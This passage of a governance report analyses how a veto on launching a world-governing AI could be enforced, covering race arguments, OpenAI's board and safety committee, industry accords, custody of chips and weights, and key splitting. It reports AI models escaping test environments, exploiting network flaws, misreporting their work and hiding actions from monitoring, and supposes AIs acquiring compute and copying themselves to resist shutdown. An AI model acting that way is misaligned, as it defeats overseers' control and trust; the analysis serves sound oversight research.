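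Some readers of the post replied that new technology is different because its effects are global and hard to reverse. If one person hadn't invented the machine gun, somebody else would have done so slightly later, but a future invention could settle humanity's fate for good. Another reader answered that every age could make the same claim. That is a fair point, but we can still judge each action by whether others could correct it. Other astronomers could check Galileo's claims, and the American government could still argue its case after Ellsberg's leak, but nobody could recall Austin's rabbits once he had released them.

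Launching a world-governing AI would be more like the case of the rabbits, because a wrongful launch could not be undone. If a veto holder wrongly refuses a good AI, the builder can ask again next year, though the delay might be terrible, since people could die of diseases the AI would have cured. Defiance has been most useful when other people could respond to it, so the historical record is only weak evidence in favour of an irreversible launch. The record does support protecting dissent before a launch, including dissent from the veto.

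### Binding one builder while the others are free

The table also shows that binding only some of the builders helps little. If a veto holder completely stops one of the five, the other four can still launch, and the chance of a wrongful launch falls from 58% to 50%. Binding two lowers it to 40%, three to 29% and four to 16%. Binding the last builder brings the largest reduction, from 16% to zero.

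In practice the result could be worse, because the easiest builder to bind is probably the most law-abiding. A company that would have checked its estimate carefully then drops out, leaving the careless ones. The veto holder would prefer to bind whichever builder has overestimated the AI the most, but doesn't know which one that is. There may also be a builder that the veto holder doesn't know about and so can't bind. Bostrom and colleagues observe that people caught in the curse may be unable to identify each other.

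The risk from imperfect enforcement also grows with the number of builders. Suppose the veto holder can enforce the veto against each of five builders with 95% reliability, and failures are independent. The chance that enforcement fails against at least one builder is then 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With ten builders it is 40%. To keep the chance at 5% with five builders, the veto holder needs about 99% reliability with each.

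A builder that gets free might not want to launch. If each builder had a 16% chance of wanting to, whether or not it could, the chance of a wrongful launch would be only about 4%. But a builder that badly wants to launch will also try hardest to get free, so the true figure is probably between 4% and 23%. If all five builders use the same kind of lock on their AIs, there may be only a 5% chance of any failure, but that failure could free all of them at once.

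### "If we do not launch, someone worse will"

A builder under a veto can object that a rival without one may launch first. Sam Altman made a similar argument in May 2015, when he wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that Musk worried that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind could create an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people at most mental work). Musk and Altman went on to help found OpenAI, so the argument led to one more builder.

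Tan finds the same reasoning among the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and calls the result a unilateralist's curse, but the mechanism differs from the one Bostrom and colleagues describe. Their agents aren't competing and go wrong because of random errors, so pooling their evidence would largely fix the problem. Tan's rivals launch because each expects the others to, and they might do so even if they agreed on all the evidence about the dangers.

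The argument needs four things to be true:

1. A rival will launch if this builder doesn't.
2. The rival's AI would be worse.
3. Launching first would stop the rival.
4. Nothing short of launching would stop it.

The builder with the saviour premium sees a 10% risk of catastrophe from its own AI and a 30% risk from its rival's. If the rival is certain to launch unless the builder launches first, the builder can cut the risk from 30% to 10% by doing so. This is a serious argument for launching, and calling the builder reckless doesn't answer it.

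The conclusion changes if the rival might not launch. If there is a 25% chance that it will, holding back carries a risk of 0.25 × 30%, or 7.5%, compared with 10% from launching. In this example, launching is less risky only if the rival is more than 33% likely to launch. Tan's model assumes the rival is sure to launch, but in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country's best choice depends on its rival's policy, the gap between their capabilities, and the harm from a superintelligence that doesn't share human goals. If that harm is large enough, it outweighs the expected benefit of racing.

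Companies would launch under some conditions. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. But it also finds that commitment devices and limits on resources can sometimes help. Whether the rival launches therefore depends partly on what outsiders do. A veto that also binds the rival would make the first premise false.

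A builder has an interest in claiming that its rival's AI is worse, and its rivals make the same claim in return. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post that disputes the argument, notes that "they" could be DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI or China. If two companies each rate their own AI at a 10% risk and the other's at 30%, at least one of them must be wrong. The company that launches will tend to be the one that rates its own AI most favorably, which is the unilateralist's curse again. If the builder's AI really carries a 25% risk and the rival's carries 30%, launching first is safer only if the rival is more than about 83% likely to launch.

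Some builders worry less about accidents than about a rival's AI working perfectly for a dictator. Safety tests can't settle that disagreement, because it is about who should hold power. But a builder that launches to prevent someone else's dictatorship would itself be taking lasting authority over the world without the world's agreement.

Launching first would often fail to stop the rival. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* contrasts nuclear weapons, which a country either has or lacks, with stealth bombers, which left the inventor's enemies with only slightly worse planes. The post argues that AI is usually more like the bomber. Being first is decisive only if an AI that passes some threshold can improve itself without limit. *Winning Arms Races* considers what a country would do with a one-year lead over China. It could try to cripple Chinese projects by hacking them,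 back air strikes on the mainland, share the technology, or enjoy the economic growth until Chinese AIs arrived.

A world-governing AI could escape this objection by taking authority over its builder's rivals too, but the builder would have to be confident that the AI is powerful enough without ever having run it outside a test. If the builder is wrong, the rival launches as well and the world faces both risks. On the figures above, the chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37%, which is worse than if the builder had obeyed the veto. If the builder is right, its AI must be able to stop an unwilling rival, possibly by force.

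The remaining claim is that there is no other way. In *Against Racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and a co-author argue that advocates of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate the private benefits and neglect the alternatives. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast isn't clearly good even for the one doing it. For a builder under a veto, the most obvious alternative is to take its evidence to the veto holder. If the rival really is about to launch something worse, the veto holder could try to stop the rival or approve the builder's launch.

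The veto holder might ignore the evidence or act too slowly, and defiance could then be the better choice. But that requires all four premises to hold and the builder to judge them better than the veto holder does. A builder that sincerely believes the argument should want the same veto to bind every rival and should help the veto holder extend it, so asking only for its own exemption gives the veto holder some reason to doubt its sincerity.

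### A lone veto can also be wrong

The curse also applies to vetoes. Bostrom and colleagues include cases in which any one member of a group can spoil an initiative, such as the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can block a resolution alone. Davis (2020) applies this to censorship in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*. If any one of several reviewers can stop publication, a single reviewer can wrongly suppress something harmless.

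For a launch with a true value of +1, one veto holder wrongly refuses 16% of the time, and if any of five can refuse, at least one does so 58% of the time, the same rates as before. One reader of Davis's post noted that countries can often get around a Security Council veto by acting outside the Council. A binding launch veto could not be bypassed like this, so a mistaken refusal would do more harm.

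Requiring a majority of five holders to approve a launch reduces the chance of each error to 3%. Because a wrongful launch can't be undone and a wrongful refusal can, it is arguably better to require four approvals out of five. The five would then approve a launch worth −1 only 0.3% of the time, but would refuse one worth +1 about 18% of the time. Engineers can build this rule into the keys that unlock an AI, so no single holder can start it.

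## Promises, boards and staff inside the company

So far this report has treated the builder as a single decision-maker. A real company consists of thousands of people, and a launch needs several of them to cooperate. Executives have to order it, the board has to leave those executives in their jobs, and engineers have to start the model. If enough of them refuse, a veto could hold even if no outsider guards the chips.

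### What insiders can do, and how they lose the power to do it

Executives can pledge publicly not to launch under certain conditions. If they break the pledge, they may lose staff, customers and the trust of regulators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, relies heavily on the pressure of losing staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomes this but worries that candidates may praise the practice just to show that they fit in.

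The executives who make a pledge can also withdraw it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, until version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the deterrence calculation, this means the company no longer has to pause when H, the loss from holding back while a rival goes ahead, is large. A builder is also most likely to resent a veto under those conditions.

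Engineers can block a launch by refusing to start the model, but only if nearly all of them refuse. Suppose 40 engineers have the necessary access and any two of them can launch. At least 39 must then refuse. If each is 90% likely to refuse, independently of the others, there is still a 92% chance that two or more will go along with the launch. To get that down to 5%, each engineer would have to be about 99% likely to refuse. Colleagues influence each other, so mass refusal and mass compliance are both more likely than this calculation suggests.

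Executives can also dismiss the people who refuse, cancel their passwords or give their work to AI agents. Some objectors resign first, after which they can still warn the public but can no longer refuse an order. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, warned publicly in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

The board has more formal power than either group, since it can dismiss a chief executive who insists on launching and appoint one who won't. But that power can be weak in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and agreed to reinstate him within days, after most employees threatened to leave.

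### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the whole company. On 17 November the board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Reuters reported that investors were considering suing the board, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to employees who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Within five days the company agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

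The board could fire the chief executive, but the employees could quit, and the company would have been worth very little without them. This gave the employees something close to a veto, which they used to overrule the board.

This tested the board's power to dismiss someone, and nobody had asked it to forbid a launch. The directors also explained their decision badly. A board that could show its staff evidence of a specific danger might keep more of them on its side. But a board that refused a launch would be asking employees to give up a product they had spent years building, along with much of the value of their shares.

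According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, Altman's removal and return set off OpenAI's effort to restructure. The company's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, pushed OpenAI to change that plan. When OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors. The nonprofit gave up its wider control over the company's management, but its board kept a Safety and Security Committee with something close to a launch veto.

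A memorandum between the California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI sets out the powers of OpenAI's safety and security committee. The committee oversees safety and security practices in "model development and deployment", and the company must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over actions in that area. The committee can order measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, may attend all the company's board meetings but can't be one of its directors.

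The committee can therefore block a product without dismissing anybody. It is less clear whether it can block a model that OpenAI uses only internally, because the most drastic measure the memorandum names is halting a release, and such a model is never released. The words "model development" probably extend the approval right to internal use, but the original grant of authority is in a board resolution of September 2024, which OpenAI had not published when a former employee and several legal advocates analysed the restructuring in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

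The attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce some of these commitments. Disputes under the California memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. If OpenAI stripped the committee of its power, or launched despite its refusal, California would have a strong case that the company had broken the agreement. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out nearly the same commitments. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

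Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could, in principle, also step in if the committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons, because committee members owe a duty to the mission. But neither attorney general received the power to refuse a launch directly. They would have to learn of the problem and persuade a judge, and the company would then have to obey the judge. The Californian memorandum provides for quarterly meetings with senior company staff and twice-yearly meetings with members of a nonprofit board committee. A launch that takes a day could easily happen between meetings without the attorney general knowing, unless someone inside the company raised the alarm.

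The bigger weakness is probably the directors themselves. At the time of the restructuring, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and OpenAI had a year to have a second nonprofit director who did not. Not For Private Gain questions whether part-time directors can oversee thousands of employees without staff of their own. It also notes that the nonprofit will receive extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives the directors a reason to prefer speed. Other shareholders can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

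Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal was arguably an attempt to do this, but its outcome hardly helps OpenAI's case. Page Hedley, the former employee behind Not For Private Gain, was more positive about the committee, counting its power to halt deployments among the restructuring's "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

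### Promises made to governments and the public

OpenAI's Charter addresses the fear of a worse rival with a pledge. If a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. The attorneys general had the new company adopt the Charter as its principles. But the pledge would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding, and Not For Private Gain found that it wasn't.

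Companies sometimes break more modest promises. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for loss of control.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* gives the signed document's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", apparently the same text. Each company promised internal controls on its models during training and deployment, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed. The accord doesn't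 explicitly give the committee power to stop a launch, though a determined committee might infer that power from its duty to make sure problems get fixed.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Trump described it as morally binding. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to dates. They are to have the internal team and the auditor by 31 December 2026 and minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committee meet by the January date. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* notes that nobody has announced a penalty for missing these dates. According to the same article, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and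 others signed the Dumfries House Principles in Britain in December. The principles include a promise to keep humans in control of AI, and it is unclear whether they bind anyone.

Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that breaks these promises after making them in public. Another Cato Institute commentary objects that no agency is responsible for judging compliance and that no threshold defines a breach. Even if the commission could act, it would do so only after a company broke its promise, which is too late if the launch succeeds.

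### Companies that stopped themselves

OpenAI paused work on its models twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In September another research model exploited a flaw in network settings and got answers from an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training and internal use of its most capable models. A ban on public release would not have covered that internal use. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, repaired the weaknesses they found, and resumed work on 1 October.

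OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports. OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns, according to Newsday's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), so staff objections can clearly influence a launch. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since a model that acts without permission and misreports its work is hard to sell. OpenAI still had the model's weights after shelving the release.

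Anthropic postponed the main training run for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company will wait longer if the improvements are not good enough by January. Anthropic is also trying out a rule against using a new frontier model to make later models more capable until 14 days after its training ends, though it can use the model for safety research in the meantime.

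The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is finished. The author still believes that the company did delay something, because its stock-market prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

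These delays are evidence against the claim that competition makes any pause impossible, since both companies gave up time while rivals were working. But they don't show leaders deferring to a judgement they rejected. In every case the company's own leaders accepted the reason for stopping and could decide when to start again, though outside pressure may have contributed. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) mentions that Florida was already seeking a court order against OpenAI that would forbid new models without additional safeguards.

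A veto binds a company only if it works even when the leaders think it is mistaken. If OpenAI's committee had refused to let training resume on 1 October, and Altman had waited despite being sure that the repairs were good enough, that would have been evidence that the veto binds the company. The pauses are little evidence of what he would have done in that situation. They were also short, while a veto on a world-governing AI might last for years and cost the company far more.

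Amodei's promise also depends on the company's judgement. He calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable and says he believes that AI can be built safely, but that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This commits Anthropic to stop only if the company itself concludes that AI cannot be built safely, so the promise would not help a veto holder who reached that conclusion when the company had not.

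### Insiders as witnesses

Staff and evaluators may be more useful to a veto holder outside the company, who needs to hear of a forbidden launch in time to stop it. In September, Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*), and Amodei writes that they have since begun work. Altman endorsed the idea and pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

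Such access can reveal problems a company has missed. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. They found a flaw that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

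A warning from evaluators deters the company only if the company expects the authorities to act on it in time. The company also gives evaluators access voluntarily, so it could withdraw that access before defying a veto. The withdrawal would itself be a warning, if the evaluators' contracts let them disclose it.

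## Custody of chips and weights

Evaluators can warn the outside world about a forbidden launch, but the builder can go ahead anyway while it owns the machines. Compute custody gives someone else full or partial control of the chips or the weights. A guard who controls the building can cut the power even if the builder rejects the veto.

How much a guard can achieve depends mostly on when the guarding starts, because running a finished model takes only a tiny fraction of the chips that trained it, as Barnett points out. Suppose a builder needs 100,000 chips to train its AI and 16 to run it. If the veto holder takes 99.9% of those chips into custody before training begins, the builder has 100 left, too few to train the model. If the veto holder waits until the day after training ends, those 100 chips are enough to run the model on six separate clusters.

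Large clusters are also much easier to find. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) judge that a data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably locate one with about 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Training clusters are at the large end of this range, and clusters that only run the finished model are at the small end.

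### Nobody can prove a deletion

A veto holder who arrives after training could order the builder to delete the weights. The builder might obey but be unable to prove it. Barnett puts the size of the leading models with published weights at about one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second network link can send in about 13 minutes.

A training run leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and developers also save snapshots, called checkpoints, throughout training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that many people can reach these files because building a model takes many teams. It recommends giving access only to people who need it, and only for as long as they do.

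Keeping a secret copy of a model costs very little. *Proof of retention*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that storing a multi-terabyte model costs a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over thirty years with backups. The post argues that companies should preserve retired models and prove that they have done so. A company can show that it still has a file by answering unpredictable questions about the contents. No such test works for deletion, because a company with a hidden copy can claim that it no longer knows the answers.

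Research on making AI models forget things has the same limit. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes a cryptographic proof that an answer came from a certified, altered model rather than the original. A builder that secretly ran the original would not issue the proof. The paper leaves physical deletion of the earlier weights out of scope and calls secure deletion a challenging problem that often requires trusted hardware. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) warns that removing training data from one store doesn't establish that it is gone from backups, caches and checkpoints. The same warning applies to weights.

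Even a tamper-proof log of the whole training run might not reveal every copy of the weights. Barnett points out that someone could extract them through a side channel, meaning physical traces such as a chip's power use. This would be much easier for the builder than for an outside thief, because the builder has the hardware. Surveillance that begins once the model exists may also miss a copy that has already been taken.

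Custody is strongest before training ends. Scher and colleagues want governments to stop dangerous systems before anyone trains them, because afterwards the rules would also have to cover inference, with more invasive controls. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button" that also acts on the supply of chips, using a global registry and records of who has held each chip. They concede that some of the mechanisms, particularly hardware changes, are not ready for use.

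This early advantage shrinks as training methods improve. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. They estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen threefold each year. If that continued for four years, the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about nine days. Barnett cites estimates of up to a factor of 60 a year, which would cut the two years to 12 days after a single year. A frontier model needs far more computation than this, so it would stay out of reach for longer. But a veto holder who guards only large clusters would have to guard smaller and smaller ones over time, or restrict research that reduces the computation training needs, as the draft agreement does.

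### Can a few chips govern the world?

The gap between training and inference may matter less for a world-governing AI than for a model that helps someone design a weapon, because a world-governing AI would probably need many copies running at once.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites Dario Amodei's estimate that the chips used to train a frontier model could afterwards run "millions" of copies of it. If 100,000 chips ran one million copies, a hidden cluster of 16 chips would run 160. Amodei also estimates that AI systems work at 10 to 100 times human speed, so at the low end the 160 copies would do the work of 1,600 people, which is fewer than many cities employ.

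The hidden workforce would be even smaller if the model needed a lot of computation for each answer. Ord calculates that if developers rely on a hundred times more inference to get good performance, the same chips run only 1% as many copies. The 16 chips would then run one or two copies or, as he notes, the original number a hundred times more slowly. A thief would still have to pay to run such a model, and the first human-level systems might cost so much to run that people could study them before they changed society. According to GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a later version of his paper, it would then matter less who has the weights and more who obtains the inference compute. Custody would therefore be useful even after training, because the veto holder could guard the large clusters and leave the builder with a file it could barely use.

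This constraint probably weakens over time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to a related argument by Ord, mainly objects that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. *Small models, big threats* (2026) calculates that some harmful AI campaigns could in theory run on chips that export controls don't cover, such as Apple's M2 Ultra. The paper accepts that nobody has fully proven that models this small are capable enough. These campaigns are also far smaller undertakings than governing the world.

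A few copies of the AI might acquire the rest of the chips they need. Barnett expects that future systems may be able to obtain compute, copy themselves to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. Getting from 16 chips to 100,000 takes between 12 and 13 doublings, which would take about six months if the AI doubled its chips every two weeks, and less than two weeks if it doubled them every day. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth. OpenAI's models showed in July 2026 that AI can break into other organisations' systems, but holding on to 100,000 chips without anyone noticing would be much harder. Instead of stealing chips, the AI could earn the money to rent them, or its builder could rent them under an innocent-looking name.

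The builder's large clusters are still worth guarding after training. Guarding them can't reliably prevent the launch, but it may make the launch take weeks instead of a day, giving somebody time to intercept it. Other chip owners would have to cooperate, since an AI that can't use its builder's data centre will look for someone else's.

### Who can switch it off

Custody can mean anything from inspector visits to a guarded building. One useful way to compare arrangements is by who could physically stop the machine if the builder refused to.

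| Arrangement | Who can cut the power | How the builder could still launch |
|---|---|---|
| Builder's own site, with inspectors | The builder | Start the model as usual |
| Third-party cloud | The cloud company | Download the weights and run them elsewhere |
| Jointly guarded facility | Any of the guards | Use a copy that got out, or win over the guards |
| Monitored clusters under the draft agreement | The site's owner and the host state | Use a small hidden cluster, or get the host state's backing |

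Inspectors at the builder's site can see and report what happens there. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes trial inspections of data centres and random audits of who holds the chips. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and American meat producers can't slaughter animals unless a federal inspector is on site. These companies comply partly because they want to stay in business, and a builder about to launch a world-governing AI might not care about that. Inspectors might also miss model weights leaving the site. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, vehicles leaving each other's former missile factories, but weights can be sent out over a cable.

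A cloud company owns the chips and rents them out, so it can cut off a customer without the customer's permission. Barnett recommends selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and offering them remote access instead, which keeps the hardware in a few large sites that governments can track. But customers can usually download their own files, including model weights, and a builder that loses one cloud can go to another. A cloud company that has invested in the builder, as Microsoft has in OpenAI, could also lose money by enforcing a veto. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that companies in the United States control about 75% of the world's AI compute, so cloud custody would be mostly American.

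In a jointly guarded facility, the builder's engineers would work inside while outsiders controlled the doors, the power and the network. Each guard could have a separate switch that stops the machine. The guards could also limit how fast data leaves the building. At 10 kilobytes per second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take more than three years. A model in a sealed test sends out little data, so the limit would hardly hinder the builder before launch. A service with millions of customers couldn't operate under it, so the builder would have to earn its money from another model.

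This is the strongest arrangement if it starts before training. Its weaknesses come mostly from the people involved. Guards may take bribes, or one of them may want the AI for itself. If any guard can stop the machine, one mistaken guard can also block a good AI. The builder also has to agree to move in, and it has the most reason to do so early, when it still needs tens of thousands of chips and perhaps permission to use them. It needs neither once it has finished weights of its own.

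### The draft agreement's monitored clusters

Scher and colleagues apply custody to whole countries. In their draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence and limits how much computation anyone may use for training.

| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model that already exists | Above 10²³ operations | Banned |
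| Any other training | Above 10²² operations | Inspectors must approve and may monitor it |
| Owning a cluster of chips | More than the capacity of 16 H100s | Owner must keep it in a declared, monitored site |

Each country would have 120 days to find all its clusters above the size limit, move them into declared facilities and register them. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials had supervised their destruction. Companies could still own their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely.

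For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be physically present and approve in writing, so either country could block a run. If the coalition's technical body couldn't verify what a cluster was doing, the owner would have to power it off, and the inspectors would check that it stayed off.

However, if the host country sided with the builder, it could remove the inspectors and start the machines. The draft lists remote deactivation as a possible safeguard, which would need locks inside the chips. Without it, the coalition would have to act against a state that refuses custody. According to the draft, leaving the chips in existence also shortens the time a country would need to break out of the agreement. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might stretch that time to a decade or more, but it would also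 end the useful work that existing AI does. The draft treats monitoring as good enough to make dismantling unnecessary.

The size limit is a bigger problem for a launch veto. Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because few individuals own that many (they cost about $500,000 in 2025) and because smaller clusters are harder to find. The limit makes it impractical to train a banned model in secret. But 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them, enough to hold a one-terabyte model. A builder who already had the weights could therefore run such a model on an unmonitored cluster. The draft would let the technical body lower the limit to 8 chips, but that wouldn't help much against a smaller or compressed model. The draft therefore depends on nobody having already trained a dangerous model.

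It also creates another copy to protect, because the technical body could demand checkpoints from monitored runs, including the finished model.

Because the draft is a ban, it has no procedure for launching a world-governing AI. Its closest provision lets the coalition authorise larger training runs as exceptions, for activities such as medical technology, and either the United States or China could veto these exceptions. If the coalition ever used this power for a world-governing AI, those two governments would hold the veto and the rest of the world would have to rely on them. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for any such agreement doesn't yet exist.

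### Splitting the key

Guards can also take custody of the weights. The builder encrypts the file, and several people each receive a share of the key that is useless on its own. Under an m-of-n quorum rule, any m of the n holders can combine their shares to restore the key.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. For a quorum of two, it relies on the fact that two points fix a straight line, while one point does not determine its slope. In the following 2-of-3 example, every result is the remainder after division by 11, so 13 becomes 2.

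1. The secret is 7. The dealer, who hands out the shares, picks a random slope, here 3, which gives the line 7 + 3x.
2. Anna receives the value at x = 1, which is 10. Ben receives the value at x = 2, which is 13 and becomes 2. Carla receives the value at x = 3, which is 16 and becomes 5.
3. Anna and Ben combine their shares. The value changes from 10 to 2 in one step, a difference of −8, which becomes 3 when they add 11. The slope is therefore 3.
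4. They go back one step from Anna's value: 10 − 3 = 7, the secret.

Ben and Carla, or Anna and Carla, would get the same answer. Anna alone learns nothing about the secret from her share of 10. Each of the eleven possible secrets has exactly one slope that would have given her that share (a secret of 4, for example, needs a slope of 6), and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all eleven are equally likely.

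A real key is a much longer number, so the calculation uses a very large prime instead of 11. A 4-of-5 quorum uses a cubic curve, which takes four points to determine. *Truth, Justice, and Secrecy* (2025), a paper on dividing resources fairly without revealing people's preferences, states the general rule that any t shares reveal the secret, while t − 1 or fewer reveal nothing. It also states that the secret is protected only if fewer than t holders collude.

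The quorum affects how likely collusion is to succeed. Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of giving in to the builder, independently of the others. The builder then gets the key 2.8% of the time under a 2-of-3 rule and 0.05% of the time under a 4-of-5 rule. If the builder is one of the three holders, it needs only one of the other two, and its chance rises to 19%. Stricter rules make it easier to lose the key by accident. If each holder instead has a 10% chance of losing their share, a 4-of-5 key becomes unusable 8% of the time. For an AI that might govern the world, this seems an acceptable risk, since the builder can train another model.

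Splitting the decryption key among several holders protects the weights only until the holders approve their use. Chips need the decrypted weights to run the model, and if the holders enter their shares into one of the builder's machines, the machine reconstructs the key and the builder can copy it. Threshold decryption avoids this. Each holder uses their own share to produce a partial result, and only the partial results are combined, so the key never exists in one place. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026) describes the method for industrial plants that want to add up their figures without revealing them to each other. With AI weights, though, the combined result is the model itself. If it appears on the builder's machines, the builder has it permanently, so holders who approve a two-week test there in effect approve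 every later use as well.

The builder can bypass the quorum by copying the weights before encrypting them, even if every key holder is honest. In the last week of training, the builder could save a checkpoint nearly as good as the finished model. It could then encrypt the official weights, divide the key among the holders, and launch the checkpoint after they refuse.

Quorum control of the weights is therefore useful only if the machines have been in custody since before training, or if the chips decrypt the weights internally and don't release them. In a jointly guarded facility, it would stop a guard from stealing a usable copy of the weights and stop the builder's staff from starting the model alone.

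### Two keys and one warhead

Armed forces apply a two-person rule to nuclear weapons. Nobody may be alone with a weapon, and missile officers have to turn two keys that are too far apart for one person to reach. *Setting a high standard for frontier*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends this kind of control for AI models as a first step. Two-person control would protect the weights from a single rogue employee. It wouldn't stop a company's managers from launching the AI, because both keyholders would work for them, just as both missile officers serve under the same commander.

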